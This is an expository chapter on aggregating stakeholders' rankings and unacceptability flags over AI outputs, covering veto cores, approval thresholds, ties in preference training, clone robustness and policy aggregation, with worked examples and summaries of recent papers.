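### When a ranking stops early

A *partial ranking* orders some of the outputs but not all of them. Suppose the two stakeholders who favour D report only their first choice. Before filling in the missing places, a developer should check whether they could change the result.

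Rankings with ties or unranked outputs can't change the winner under the lexicographic rule, because A still has the most first places. They can't change the Bucklin winner, C, either. Nine other stakeholders already rank C in their top two, while at most seven stakeholders can have A there and at most six can have B.

The Borda count does depend on them. Without the points the two have yet to give, C has 18, B has 17 and A has 15. Either B or C could win outright, and A could at best tie.

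If the developer treats the three unranked outputs as tied and splits the points for their places equally, each gets one point from each of the two stakeholders. C then beats B by 20 points to 19. But both stakeholders prefer B to C, and if they had ranked every output, B would have won by 21 to 20.

It therefore makes sense to count the preferences people have reported, work out which outputs could still win, and ask further questions only if more than one could. This also saves stakeholders from ordering outputs that cannot win. Rejecting an output is a separate judgment from leaving it unranked, and the next section covers it.

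### Leaving outputs unordered when the group disagrees

A group can be undecided as well as a person. Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, sort outputs into tiers and claim that one output is better than another only if they are in different tiers. The developer sets a *dissent limit*, the largest share of people that any such claim may overrule, which must be below one half. The method then works as follows:

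1. For each pair of outputs x and y, count the people who rank x at least as high as y. Do the same for y over x, so that a tie counts in both directions.
2. Draw an arrow from x to y if the count for x over y is a larger share of the group than the dissent limit.
3. Put two outputs in the same tier if a path of arrows leads from each to the other.
4. Order the tiers so that every arrow between them points downwards.

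For the original eleven rankings, a limit below 5/11 puts all four outputs in one tier, with none ranked above another. A limit of 5/11 or higher gives the full order B, C, D, A, which goes against five people's preferences on several pairs.

A causes this. Five people prefer it to every other output and six prefer every other output to it, so at any limit below 5/11 arrows run both ways between A and each of the others, which puts all the outputs in one tier. If the developer withdraws A, a limit between 2/11 and 5/11 puts B and C in the top tier and D below them. At most two people disagree with that. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that adding an output can merge tiers but never reverse their order, which is useful when a system keeps generating new candidates.

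The method treats a missing preference as a tie. Since a tie counts in both directions, this amounts to assuming that the person might disagree with any conclusion. Any conclusion the method still supports will hold whatever the missing preferences turn out to be.

Counting tied or unranked outputs as ranked at least as high as each other is sensible when information is missing, but it is a poor way to treat real indifference. Suppose a twelfth person likes all four outputs equally. Six of the twelve now rank A at least as high as B, which exceeds any limit below one half. The same is true for A against C and D, so one indifferent person keeps all four outputs in a single tier at every permitted limit. As with the quotas, the developer should leave out people who have declared complete indifference, but keep those whose answers are missing.

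Kadekodi and colleagues tried the method on five sets of preferences, about basketball players, contestants in a television show, law schools, computer science departments and sushi. At the highest permitted limit, it found a single best item in every set except law schools, where Stanford and Yale tied for first. It produced a complete order only for sushi, and producing that order meant overruling up to 48 per cent of people on a comparison.

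Deleting a tenth of the individual preferences at random reversed none of the tiered ranking's comparisons. Most of the standard rankings had fewer than 5 per cent of their comparisons reversed on average, though one method had 29.5 per cent reversed on the law schools. The tiered ranking is stable partly because it orders so few pairs. For the computer science departments, it left 95.5 per cent of pairs unordered.

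In a further test, Kadekodi and colleagues used the method to combine five people's judgments of whether chatbot conversations were toxic, and trained a small language model on the result. Measured against the judgments of 118 other people, the model had an average error rate of 39.9 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for a model trained on labels from a version of the Borda count. This is encouraging, but it rests on one group of five annotators. The researchers also dropped every answer of "unsure", so the test is little help in deciding how to handle people who can't decide.

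A system that has to return one output still needs a way to choose within the top tier. If B and C are both in it, the developer at least knows that choosing between them will overrule a substantial minority, and the stakeholders may want to talk further first.

### Teaching a model about ties

Ties raise a similar problem in training, because the Bradley–Terry model does not allow for them. Developers often discard tied pairs. Meta's team discarded pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3 by *direct preference optimisation*, a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

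Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, kept the tied pairs and used two models from the 1960s and 1970s that give ties a probability of their own. In the older one, by Rao and Kupper, a person notices that one output is better only if the difference is large enough:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z) − a))

Here r is the reward and a is the threshold for noticing a difference. Swapping y and z gives the probability that z wins, and the rest is the probability of a tie. Chen and colleagues set a to about 1.1, so that equally good outputs tie half the time. If y's reward is one point higher than z's, y wins 47.5 per cent of the time, ties 41.5 per cent and loses 11 per cent. In the second model, by Davidson, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities.

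In tests on translation and summarising, adding tied pairs to ordinary training made the results worse. With either tie model, the trained system did about as well as one trained only on clear preferences and stayed closer to its original behaviour. The Rao–Kupper version also correctly distinguished clear preferences from ties in new translations 73 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a system trained without ties.

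However, Chen and colleagues inferred these ties from scores instead of asking people. For translation, they took the two versions with the closest automatic quality scores, and for summaries they used the scores of a model they had already trained. A tie in their data therefore means "about equally good" by definition. If a stakeholder declines to choose because both options have serious drawbacks, these models will learn only that the options have similar rewards, which is the assumption the kidney study rejected.

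In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) present a later method for training on ties that also extends the Bradley–Terry model. They call their data "ternary" because a comparison has three possible answers. Other researchers instead use the word for a choice among three responses.

### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use it in that second sense. They consider a developer who knows that people want different things but not who wants what. They show that if each person compares only two responses, the mix of preferences may not be identifiable, however many people take part, but it can become identifiable if each person picks the best of three.

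For example, suppose half of a population likes long answers and the other half likes short ones equally strongly. Comparing any two lengths then splits the population evenly. Suppose people instead choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, scored −1, 0 and 1 for length. If half of them give length a weight of 3 and the rest give it −3, people choose the medium answer only about 5 per cent of the time. If nobody cared about length, they would choose it a third of the time.

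The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that responses vary enough in those features, and that a person's preferences are unrelated to which responses they see. None of these conditions is guaranteed for a language model's answers, whose relevant features are hard even to list.

The word "necessity" in the paper's subtitle overstates the case for three-way data, because the proof that two-way comparisons fail applies when each person makes only one. In the same paper, Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied two-way comparisons from the same person also reveal that person's weights, though the number needed grows with the number of features. Halpern and colleagues likewise describe work in which two comparisons per person were enough under certain assumptions.

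Their experiment moderately supports the claim. They simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated person answer one question. An algorithm then sorted the simulated people into likely types and trained a separate model for each type.

| Simulated type | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with three options | Accuracy when the types are known |
|---|---|---|---|
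| First | 52% | 58% | 76% |
| Its opposite | 55% | 58% | 77% |
| Third | 65% | 63% | 71% |

A third option helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was slightly lower for the remaining type. Even with three options, the algorithm did much worse on the opposite types than it would have if the types had been known.

When stakeholders rank four outputs, they also reveal their favourite among any three of them. A developer loses this information by splitting the rankings into separate pairs and discarding the record of who gave which answer.

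## What should happen to outputs that some stakeholders find unacceptable?

A stakeholder who ranks an output last may still be able to live with it, while one who ranks it third may think that the system should never give it. Every complete ranking has a last place, however good or bad the outputs are, so a developer who wants to know which outputs people reject has to ask separately. An *unacceptable flag* is a stakeholder's statement that the system should not select an output. Suppose the eleven stakeholders flag the outputs as follows:

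| Number of stakeholders | Ranking | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A C B D | D |
| 4 | B C D A | A |
| 2 | D B C A | C and A |

All five people who rank B third accept it, while both people who rank C third reject it. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, put a bar between the outputs a person accepts and those they reject, so the last ranking becomes D B | C A. They argue that neither the ranking nor the position of the bar can be worked out from the other, although anyone who accepts an output must also accept every output they rank higher.

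Where people set the threshold for acceptable outputs depends on the question they are asked. The lecture slides for *PHIL 308S*, a course on voting theory, treat approval as a judgment that an option is good, with a zero in the ranking to separate good options from bad ones. This is a higher standard than being tolerable, since someone might not approve of a mediocre draft but have no objection if the system selects it. The reasons people give can help show what they object to. In OpenAI's data, one participant flagged two of the four answers about beef because they imposed an opinion. That is an objection to a type of answer, and it would apply even if all four had been of that type.

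### One objection or a minimum level of support

The strictest approach lets any stakeholder block any output. In the example this removes A, C and D and leaves B, which everyone accepts.

This result depends on at least one output having no flags. If just one person had also flagged B, nothing would be left, and this is more likely in larger groups. If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of flagging an output, the chance that nobody flags it is 57 per cent with eleven people but less than 1 per cent with a hundred. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) studied 319 cases from CoVal, the dataset of people's rankings and flags described earlier. In 144 of them, each of the four responses had at least one flag, so individual vetoes would have left nothing to return. An individual veto seems right for an output that would publish someone's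 medical history, since nobody else can agree to that for them, but it is much harder to justify for an answer about beef.

A developer can instead require a minimum level of support. If s(x) is the number of stakeholders who accept output x, an *approval threshold* of α keeps x when

s(x) ≥ αn

where n is the number of stakeholders. B has 11 acceptances, C has 9, D has 6 and A has 5. A majority threshold therefore keeps B, C and D, a threshold of 80 per cent keeps B and C, and one of 90 per cent keeps only B.

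A threshold is attractive because it lets the developer judge each output separately, so generating a fifth draft doesn't change the verdicts on the first four. Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only rules that judge outputs separately while treating all people alike, treating outputs alike if everyone values them equally, and never excluding an output because another person accepts it.

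But under a threshold, scattered complaints count the same as a group's shared objection. D passes the majority threshold with six acceptances, although the other five stakeholders all reject it and rank it last. If those five were the only people living on the street that plan D would flood, a six-to-five majority would be a poor reason to keep it.

### Counting again after an output is removed

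Once A is excluded, the developer has to decide whether the outputs ranked below it move up a place. If they do, C wins under the lexicographic rule, as an earlier section showed. If they keep their original places, the five stakeholders who ranked A first have no first choice among the remaining outputs, and B wins instead.

| Rule applied to B, C and D | Ranks recounted without A | Original ranks kept |
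|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rank rule | C | B |
| Bucklin rule | B | C |
| Borda count | B | B |
| Pairwise majority | B | B |

The Bucklin rule's result changes in the opposite direction. The original ranks still favour C, but a recount favours B, which all eleven stakeholders then have in their top two, compared with nine for C.

Recounting without A is better. A was never a permissible choice, and if it keeps its places in the rankings, the five people who ranked it first add nothing to the count of first places. They would then have less influence than everyone else because they ranked honestly.

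The result also depends on how many outputs the filter removes. If it removes D as well as A, the two stakeholders who ranked D first count towards B instead, which gives B six first places to C's five. The lexicographic rule selects B after this recount. Those two stakeholders are also the only ones who find C unacceptable, so whether they get an output they reject depends on whether the filter keeps D, even though D had no chance of winning.

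### Two rules that use rankings and flags together

Brams and Sanver propose two rules that avoid a separate filtering step. *Fallback voting* is the Bucklin rule, except that each stakeholder ranks only the outputs they accept. An output still needs the support of more than half of all the stakeholders. If no output has that support once all the rankings are counted, the output that the most stakeholders accept wins. In the example, all eleven stakeholders accept their first two choices, so the count stops at second places as before and C wins.

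*Preference approval voting* uses the full rankings and starts from the flags:

1. Count how many stakeholders accept each output. If no more than one output has a majority, the output with the most acceptances wins.
2. If several have a majority, compare them head to head. An output that beats all the others wins.
3. If the majorities form a cycle, the output in the cycle with the most acceptances wins.

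B, C and D all have majority acceptance. B is the Condorcet winner, so it beats the other two and this rule selects it.

Fallback voting requires less work, because nobody has to rank the outputs they reject. But Brams and Sanver give a profile in which you can't tell from the fallback voting ballots which output would have won under the other rule. This matters little in the example, where the only missing information is that the two stakeholders who reject both C and A prefer C to A. Anyone who accepts B and rejects C evidently prefers B to C, so a developer could still work out that B beats C.

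The choice of C is harder to defend here than when the stakeholders had given only rankings, because two people say that the system should not select C and everyone accepts B. Fallback voting still selects C because it stops counting before the third places that would show B's full support. Preference approval voting can also pass over an option that everyone accepts. If two voters submit a b | c and a third submits b c | a, all three accept b, but the rule selects a because two of them prefer it to b. In one profile of seven voters, it selects the option that the fewest voters accept, even though all seven accept another option.

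Brams and Sanver regard this as a strength. Like critics of the Borda count, they worry about bland winners, and they expect that a rule will encourage candidates to take coherent positions if it sometimes passes over an option everybody accepts. That is a reasonable hope for politicians, who can change their platforms. It is a weaker reason for an AI system to give an output that a third of the people affected have asked it not to give, when nobody objects to another available output.

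Under both rules, accepting an output or moving it up in a ranking can never make that output lose. Kamwa, in *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences*, shows that the two rules satisfy the same criteria and fail the same ones, and that both are Pareto optimal, unlike a plain count of acceptances. When everyone accepts two outputs, a plain count leaves them tied even if every stakeholder prefers the same one.

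Neither rule guarantees that the winner is acceptable to most people. Both return the best-supported output even if four people accept it and seven reject it.

### Blocking power in proportion to size

A single person can block any output if every stakeholder has a veto, but a minority of five has no such power if blocking requires a majority. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin introduced a rule between these two, the *veto core*, based on the idea that a group should be able to block a share of the options proportional to its share of the people.

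Each of the eleven stakeholders has an eleventh of the total veto power, and excluding one of the four outputs takes more than a quarter of it. Two stakeholders together have 18 per cent, which is too little. Three have 27 per cent, enough to exclude one output they all dislike, and six have 55 per cent, enough to exclude two.

Dong and colleagues adapt the idea to flags in what they call the *disapproval veto core*. Let B_S(x) be the set of outputs that everyone in a group S prefers to x, and let m be the number of outputs. The group can block x if all its members find x unacceptable and

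|S|/n > 1 − |B_S(x)|/m

The left side is the group's share of the people. The right side is the share of outputs that the group would have to exclude to be sure of getting something that all its members prefer to x. Applied to the example, this gives:

| Output | People who reject it | Outputs they all prefer to it | Their share of people | Share they must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
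| A | 6 | B, C, D | 6/11 | 1/4 | Blocked |
| B | 0 | – | – | – | Stays |
| C | 2 | D, B | 2/11 | 1/2 | Stays |
| D | 5 | A, B, C | 5/11 | 1/4 | Blocked |

So B and C remain. The core removes D, which the majority threshold does not. Any three of the five people who reject D could have blocked it. The two who reject C cannot block it, because they are few and rank C third.

The condition about flags prevents people from blocking outputs they accept. Suppose six stakeholders rather than five had the ranking A C B D, and everyone still accepted B. Six people can exclude half of the outputs, so under Moulin's original version, which uses only rankings, they could block B simply because they prefer A and C.

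Another advantage of Moulin's core is that it always leaves at least one output, because excluding all of them would take more blocking power than all the stakeholders have together. Moulin showed that no rule can give groups more blocking power than his core does without sometimes excluding every output. The disapproval veto core also always leaves at least one output, since flags only restrict who can block.

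### Which outputs should be expensive to block

The budget treats all outputs as equally costly to exclude. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes a more general version in which people have weights p and outputs have weights q, each adding up to 1. Using rankings alone, a group S can block x if everyone in S prefers all of some set D to x, and

p(S) > 1 − q(D)

Equal weights give Moulin's core, and weighting each output by its share of first places gives the *plurality veto core*. Both leave B and C in the example, but they serve different goals. The plurality veto core has a metric distortion (the worst-case ratio of total distances) of at most 3, the best possible limit. For Moulin's core, the worst case with m outputs is 2m − 1, or 7 for four outputs.

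Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, therefore say that strong protection for minorities makes the worst case worse, and propose weighting outputs by how many people rank them in the top k. Higher values of k protect minorities better, but by Rossi's bounds, the worst case for four outputs rises from 3 when k is 1 to 5 when k is 2 and 7 when k is 3 or 4. As with high quotas, someone who wants to prevent serious harm to a few people might well accept this.

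The plurality veto core has a defect: it can fail to rule out an output that every stakeholder ranks below another. If two stakeholders rank four outputs w > x > y > z and z > x > y > w, both prefer x to y. But x has no weight because neither ranks it first, so their shared preference for it doesn't help them block y, and all four outputs remain tied.

Rossi solves this by adding a small amount ε to every output's weight and rescaling. The pair can then block y, and in this example x is the only output left. Adding too much would raise the worst-case distortion, but Rossi proves that a small enough amount does not, because rank counts change only by whole numbers. For eleven stakeholders and four outputs, any ε below 1/29 keeps the limit at 3.

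### Three reasons to withhold consent

Dong and colleagues study a question that comes before picking a winner: which options should a group consent to at all? Their rules can return several options, all of them or none, and someone else makes the final choice among those that pass. They give three reasons for excluding an option:

- **Insufficient support.** Too few people accept it. An approval threshold deals with this.
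- **Harm to a minority.** It comes at a disproportionate cost to a group with a shared objection. The disapproval veto core deals with this.
- **A decisively better option.** Some people reject it although another option has no objections.

For the last of these they define the *disapproval Smith set*, which compares outputs in pairs. Let n(x, y) be the number of people who accept x and reject y, plus the number who reject both but prefer x. Output x matches or beats y if

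n(x, y) ≥ n(y, x)

The set contains every output that can reach each of the others through a chain of such comparisons. In the example, B beats A by 6 to 0, D by 5 to 0 and C by 2 to 0, so the set contains only B.

C loses to B by 2 to 0 even though five people prefer C. Those five accept both outputs, so their preference doesn't count in this comparison, and the two people who reject C decide it. This follows from the principle that avoiding an unacceptable output matters more than getting the better of two acceptable ones. It also partly restores individual vetoes, because whenever some output has no flags, any flagged output is excluded, even if only one person flagged it and everyone else prefers it.

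Each of these rules addresses only one of the reasons. The disapproval veto core can include an output that nobody accepts, while the majority threshold and the disapproval Smith set give no blocking power to groups smaller than half.

Increasing everyone's veto budget is one way to make the veto core require more support. Dong and colleagues multiply the budget by a number ω, so that a group can block x if all its members reject x and

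ω|S|/n > 1 − |B_S(x)|/m

If ω is 2, any majority can block anything it rejects, so every surviving output has the support of at least half the people. But doubling the budget doubles the power of every small group too. Their preferred alternative is the *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares the group with the number of people who accept x instead of with everyone:

|S|/s(x) > 1 − |B_S(x)|/m

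It also excludes any output that nobody accepts. In the example, the two people who reject C now count as 2/9 instead of 2/11, which is still well below the half needed to exclude it, so B and C remain.

The next table shows how many of the four outputs a group of each size can be sure of excluding if all the other stakeholders accept all four.

| Group size (of 11) | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted core | Doubled budget |
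|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The approval-weighted core treats groups of up to three people as the basic core does, but the power it gives a group grows quickly beyond that size. In general, a group of s people can exclude a share s/(n − s) of the outputs, which is close to s/n when the group is small and reaches 1 when the group is half of all n people.

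To cover all three reasons, Dong and colleagues first apply the approval-weighted core, then apply the disapproval Smith set to the outputs that remain. In the example, this leaves B. The combination keeps the core's guarantees for majorities and minorities, and when some outputs have no flags, it returns exactly those outputs.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues ran these rules on CoVal and four other collections of preferences. The political cases come from election surveys that asked which candidates people approved of. For the other three collections, they calculated acceptance. In the kidney cases, they used the reported priorities of 301 people and counted a simulated patient as acceptable to a person if the patient scored above zero under that person's priorities. For Moral Machine, the voters were 137 countries and the options were 100 random policies. The synthetic cases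 had 50 simulated voters and five options.

| Dataset | Cases | Disapproval veto core admits an option without majority support | Majority threshold admits an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |

For CoVal, the veto core and the majority threshold each failed the other's standard in about one case in six. The veto core did much worse elsewhere. Its least-supported option was approved by only 4 per cent of voters in the typical political case and 8 per cent in the typical kidney case. The majority threshold's failures depended heavily on how people's preferences were arranged. Of its 115 failures on synthetic data, 68 came from the 100 cases in which Dong and colleagues placed voters and options at random along a line.

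The CoVal results are the most relevant to AI outputs. The table below includes two simpler rules for comparison. One admits a response if its average score meets people's average standard for acceptance. The other picks the response that falls short of people's standards by the smallest total amount. The last column covers only the 175 cases in which at least one response had no flags.

| Rule | Admits a response without majority support | Admits a response that a minority could block | Admits a flagged response when an unflagged one exists |
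|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 | 0 | 154 |
| Approval-weighted core | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted core, then Smith set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 9 | 12 | 132 |
| Smallest shortfall | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the zeros were certain in advance, because Dong and colleagues had proved that those rules meet those standards. The failures are more informative because they show that the problems are common in real preferences as well as in constructed examples. The smallest-shortfall rule failed only eight times, even though it has no guarantee for majorities or minorities.

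Flagging was optional, and Dong and colleagues count every unflagged response as accepted. Participants who thought a response was poor but did not flag it, or who skipped the question, therefore count as supporters, which probably makes support look higher than it is. Dong and colleagues also say that they dropped prompts without flags, but participants flagged something in more than a quarter of all assessments, so one would expect far more than 319 prompts to qualify.

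Participants also sometimes contradicted themselves by ranking a flagged response above an unflagged one. Dong and colleagues let the flag decide in such cases. If someone ranks the responses A B C D and flags only B, the method moves C and D up to the person's standard for acceptance, so that A, C and D tie above B. This keeps the flag but discards the fact that the person liked A best. Asking the participant again would be better where possible, since one of the two answers may be a mistake.

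In the political data, many voters ranked only their favourites, and Dong and colleagues treated all unranked candidates as tied. They warn that this may have influenced the results, and recommend asking voters about their least preferred candidates when the aim is to protect minorities.

The rules also differ in how many options they leave. On synthetic data, the disapproval veto core admitted 55 to 60 per cent of the options and the approval-weighted core 27 to 30 per cent, regardless of the number of options. The combination with the Smith set admitted 15 to 20 per cent when there were five options but only about 3.5 per cent when there were fifty. With five options, it therefore admitted one or fewer on average, and probably none in some cases.

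In all 60 Moral Machine cases, at least one of the 100 policies was acceptable to every country. This fits the broad agreement that Baharav and colleagues found in data from the same source. These cases are therefore a weak test of how the rules would handle a deeply divided group.

### Guarantees that conflict

Protecting minorities and requiring majority support can be flatly incompatible. Suppose three stakeholders consider outputs w, x, y and z, with a bar before the ones they reject:

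- x y | z w
- w y | z x
- w x | z y

Two of the three stakeholders accept w, two accept x and two accept y, while nobody accepts z. A majority threshold therefore keeps w, x and y. Under the disapproval veto core, each person has a third of the budget, which is enough to exclude their last choice. This excludes w, x and y and leaves only z, which fails the majority threshold, so no output passes both tests.

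Dong and colleagues discuss a general version of this example. When there are more options than people, proportional blocking power lets every individual veto at least one option. The approval-weighted core then returns nothing, which at least reflects the disagreement. Dong and colleagues suggest that a group willing to give minorities less than proportional power could reasonably return w, x and y instead. Most groups would surely prefer that to z.

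The protection that a veto core gives also depends on what else the system generates. The five stakeholders who reject D can block it when they have to exclude only one output in four. If the system adds two drafts that they like even less, they have to exclude three in six, and five out of eleven people can't exclude half. D would return to the list although nobody had changed their mind about it. The approval-weighted core is more robust, because it compares the five objectors with D's six supporters. It would take fourteen such drafts to protect D. A threshold isn't affected at all. A developer who uses a veto core should therefore remove obviously bad drafts first, and should not let the person who wants D decide how many drafts to generate. (The next section considers veto cores for very large sets of possible outputs.)

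Under the basic veto core, adding a person who rejects an output can unblock it. If three of eleven people reject an output and rank it last of four, they can block it, because 3/11 is more than a quarter. If a twelfth person joins who also rejects the output but ranks it third, the original three become exactly a quarter of the group, which is not enough to block it. All four together can't block it either, because they agree on too few better outputs.

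Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in the version with doubled budgets by searching for admitted options that would have been excluded if some of the people who reject them had not taken part. They found such options in 31 of the 319 CoVal cases, 176 of the 600 synthetic cases and 56 of the 60 kidney cases. This can't happen with the approval-weighted core, because a new objector doesn't change the number of supporters. That is a good practical reason to prefer it to the doubled budget, since few stakeholders would trust a process in which objecting to an output could get it admitted.

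### When no output is left

Majority thresholds, individual vetoes and the approval-weighted core can all exclude every output. A developer could avoid this by using a rule that always returns an output, as fallback voting does, but in the hardest cases that means giving people something most of them reject. It is usually better to let the filter return nothing and to decide beforehand what the system will do in that case.

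The system can generate new outputs, and the blocking rules help because they identify who objected. If D fails because five people who live on one street reject it, the developer can ask them why and have the system write a version without the part they object to. With a threshold, the developer can test the new draft alone, but with a veto core, they have to rerun it on the whole set. There should be a limit on the number of attempts, because if a developer keeps generating drafts and uses a model to predict people's flags, some draft will eventually pass because the model is wrong about it.

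Stakeholders can also discuss the outputs. Dong and colleagues see their rules as complementing consent-based citizens' assemblies, in which a group negotiates first and counts preferences only if it still disagrees. Negotiation is worth the time for a plan that will affect a town for years, but hardly for one chatbot reply.

The system can abstain. A chatbot can decline to take a position on eating beef and describe the main views instead, though some stakeholders may find that answer unacceptable too. For a decision with serious consequences, abstaining may mean passing the question to a person. Dong and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid, where the operator decides which actions an automated system may take without human approval.

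Finally, there may be a default, such as last year's plan. Brams and Sanver recall that in an earlier version of fallback bargaining, negotiators ranked only the options they preferred to "impasse", meaning no agreement. Similarly, a stakeholder should flag an output as unacceptable if they would rather have the default, which gives the flag a precise meaning. A majority threshold then keeps an output only if at least half the stakeholders would take it over the default, a rule that is easy to explain to people who disagree with the result.

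Stakeholders also need to know the default before they flag anything. Someone might call an emergency plan unacceptable when they imagine a better one, but accept it when the alternative is no plan at all. The default gives power to whoever benefits from it, because they can get it by rejecting everything else. (A later section discusses false flags.) If the default is last year's plan, which sent all the floodwater to one street, people who live elsewhere have little reason to accept a new one. A better default in that case would be one that nobody would choose for their own advantage, such as a temporary plan that spreads the water evenly until the group agrees.

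## What does a rank mean when the possible outputs cannot all be listed?

Nine of the eleven stakeholders rank C second, but only among the four drafts the system happened to generate. A language model could write thousands of other answers to the same request, and each one that a stakeholder likes better than C would move C down that person's list.

### A near-copy changes the winner

Suppose the system also generates A2, which is A with a few words changed. Three of A's five supporters prefer A and two prefer A2, but all five still rank both directly above C. The other six rank both at the bottom.

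| Number of stakeholders | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, A2, C, B, D |
| 2 | A2, A, C, B, D |
| 4 | B, C, D, then A and A2 in either order |
| 2 | D, B, C, then A and A2 in either order |

A now has three first places and A2 has two, so B leads with four and the lexicographic rule selects B instead of A. The Bucklin rule switches from C to B. Nine people had C in their top two, but A2 has pushed it to third for five of them, leaving four. Six people have B in their top two, making it the only output with a majority.

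B still beats every other output head to head, so pairwise majority still selects it. The Borda count also still selects B, by 27 points to 26, because adding A2 raises the scores of B and C by six points each. But the Borda winner would change if, instead of A2, the system generated C2, a slightly worse version of C that everyone ranks directly below it. C would gain a point from each of the eleven stakeholders, while B would gain one only from the six who prefer it to C2, so C would win by 31 points to 27. A near-copy can therefore hurt an output by taking some of its first-place rankings, or help it by adding an output that it beats.

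In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition that rules out both effects. Outputs are *clones* if no stakeholder ranks any other output between them, as with A and A2. A rule satisfies *independence of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which output wins when none of them does.

Schulze's method satisfies this condition, but the simpler rule of picking the output whose worst defeat is narrowest does not. Suppose the system replaces B with three versions, which everyone ranks next to each other. Four stakeholders rank them B1 B2 B3, four rank them B2 B3 B1 and three rank them B3 B1 B2. Each version loses to another version by at least 7 to 4, while the worst defeats of A and C are only 6 to 5. The simpler rule therefore ties A and C for first place, even though every version of B beats both. Schulze's method still selects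 a version of B.

The condition covers only perfect clones. If one stakeholder ranked C between A and A2, then A and A2 would no longer be clones and the condition would not apply. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues call it brittle for this reason in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), and cite an election in which near-clones affect the result of Schulze's method.

When there are only a few drafts, a developer can merge near-copies before counting the rankings and choose between them afterwards. Merging A and A2 restores the original result. But similar wording is a poor test of whether two drafts are the same, since two flood plans might differ only in the name of the street they flood. A safer test is that no stakeholder ranks another draft between them.

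### Near-copies in training data

Merging by hand is impractical for the datasets that developers use to train reward models. People often choose their own questions, and language models write many of the responses, so some types of response can be much more common than others. A standard reward model orders responses much as the Borda count does, so C2 would also raise C's position in the model's ordering.

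*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extends Tideman's condition to near-copies. Under the extended condition, adding a response close enough to an existing one must change every reward only slightly. Standard training violates this condition even when the data match people's true preferences exactly.

Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others. Each response is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Its weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. In their example, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth is added next to the last of these, the two close neighbours get 0.025 and 0.395, while the other two fall only slightly,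 to 0.34 and 0.24.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if people's values change gradually from one point to the next. The proof also assumes that people choose almost at random between near-copies, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for outputs of nearly equal value. But all eleven stakeholders rank C above C2. If C and C2 each took half of C's old weight, C would still overtake B. When stakeholders consistently rank one copy above the other, as they do here, merging the copies works better than reweighting them.

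Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the averages stayed roughly the same after the near-copies were added.

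This shows that the problem can occur, but Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't show how often. They built the descriptions around three topics, and ordinary answers to that prompt might be more balanced. The method also requires defining the whole space of possible responses. They used a cube in the space of text representations and got similar results with other choices, but most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to any sensible answer.

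### Shares instead of places

A different approach is to stop counting places and ask how an output compares with everything the system could have produced. If the system draws its outputs at random from some distribution, then

share of output x for stakeholder i = probability that i prefers x to a randomly drawn output

An output's place in a ranking keeps falling as the system generates more drafts, but the share of drafts ranked below it settles, as percentages in a poll do when more people answer. If A, B, C and D are equally likely, each of A's five supporters prefers C to half of what the system produces. Splitting A's probability between A and A2 leaves that share at a half. But if all five drafts are equally likely, versions of A appear more often than before, and C's share falls to two-fifths.

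The meaning of a share therefore depends on the distribution. Treating every possible text as equally likely would be useless, because nearly all strings of characters are gibberish and everyone would rank any coherent answer above almost all of them. For plans that a machine carries out step by step, there is a more natural way to measure the options.

### Measuring a space of plans

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies plans of this kind. A *policy* states how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. Each stakeholder has their own rewards for what happens, and prefers policies that bring them more reward on average. The paper's experiments have 243 situations and six possible actions. Even if we count only policies that always take the same action in a given situation, there are about 10¹⁸⁹ of them, too many for anyone to rank.

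They describe a policy by how often, in the long run, it leads to each action in each situation. All the possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat sides in a space of many dimensions. To find the value of a policy for a stakeholder, multiply each frequency by that stakeholder's reward and add up. The policies that the stakeholder likes no better than policy π then lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid, and π's share is

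F(π) = volume on that side of the cut / total volume

Doubling all of one stakeholder's rewards leaves the cut where it was, so nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers.

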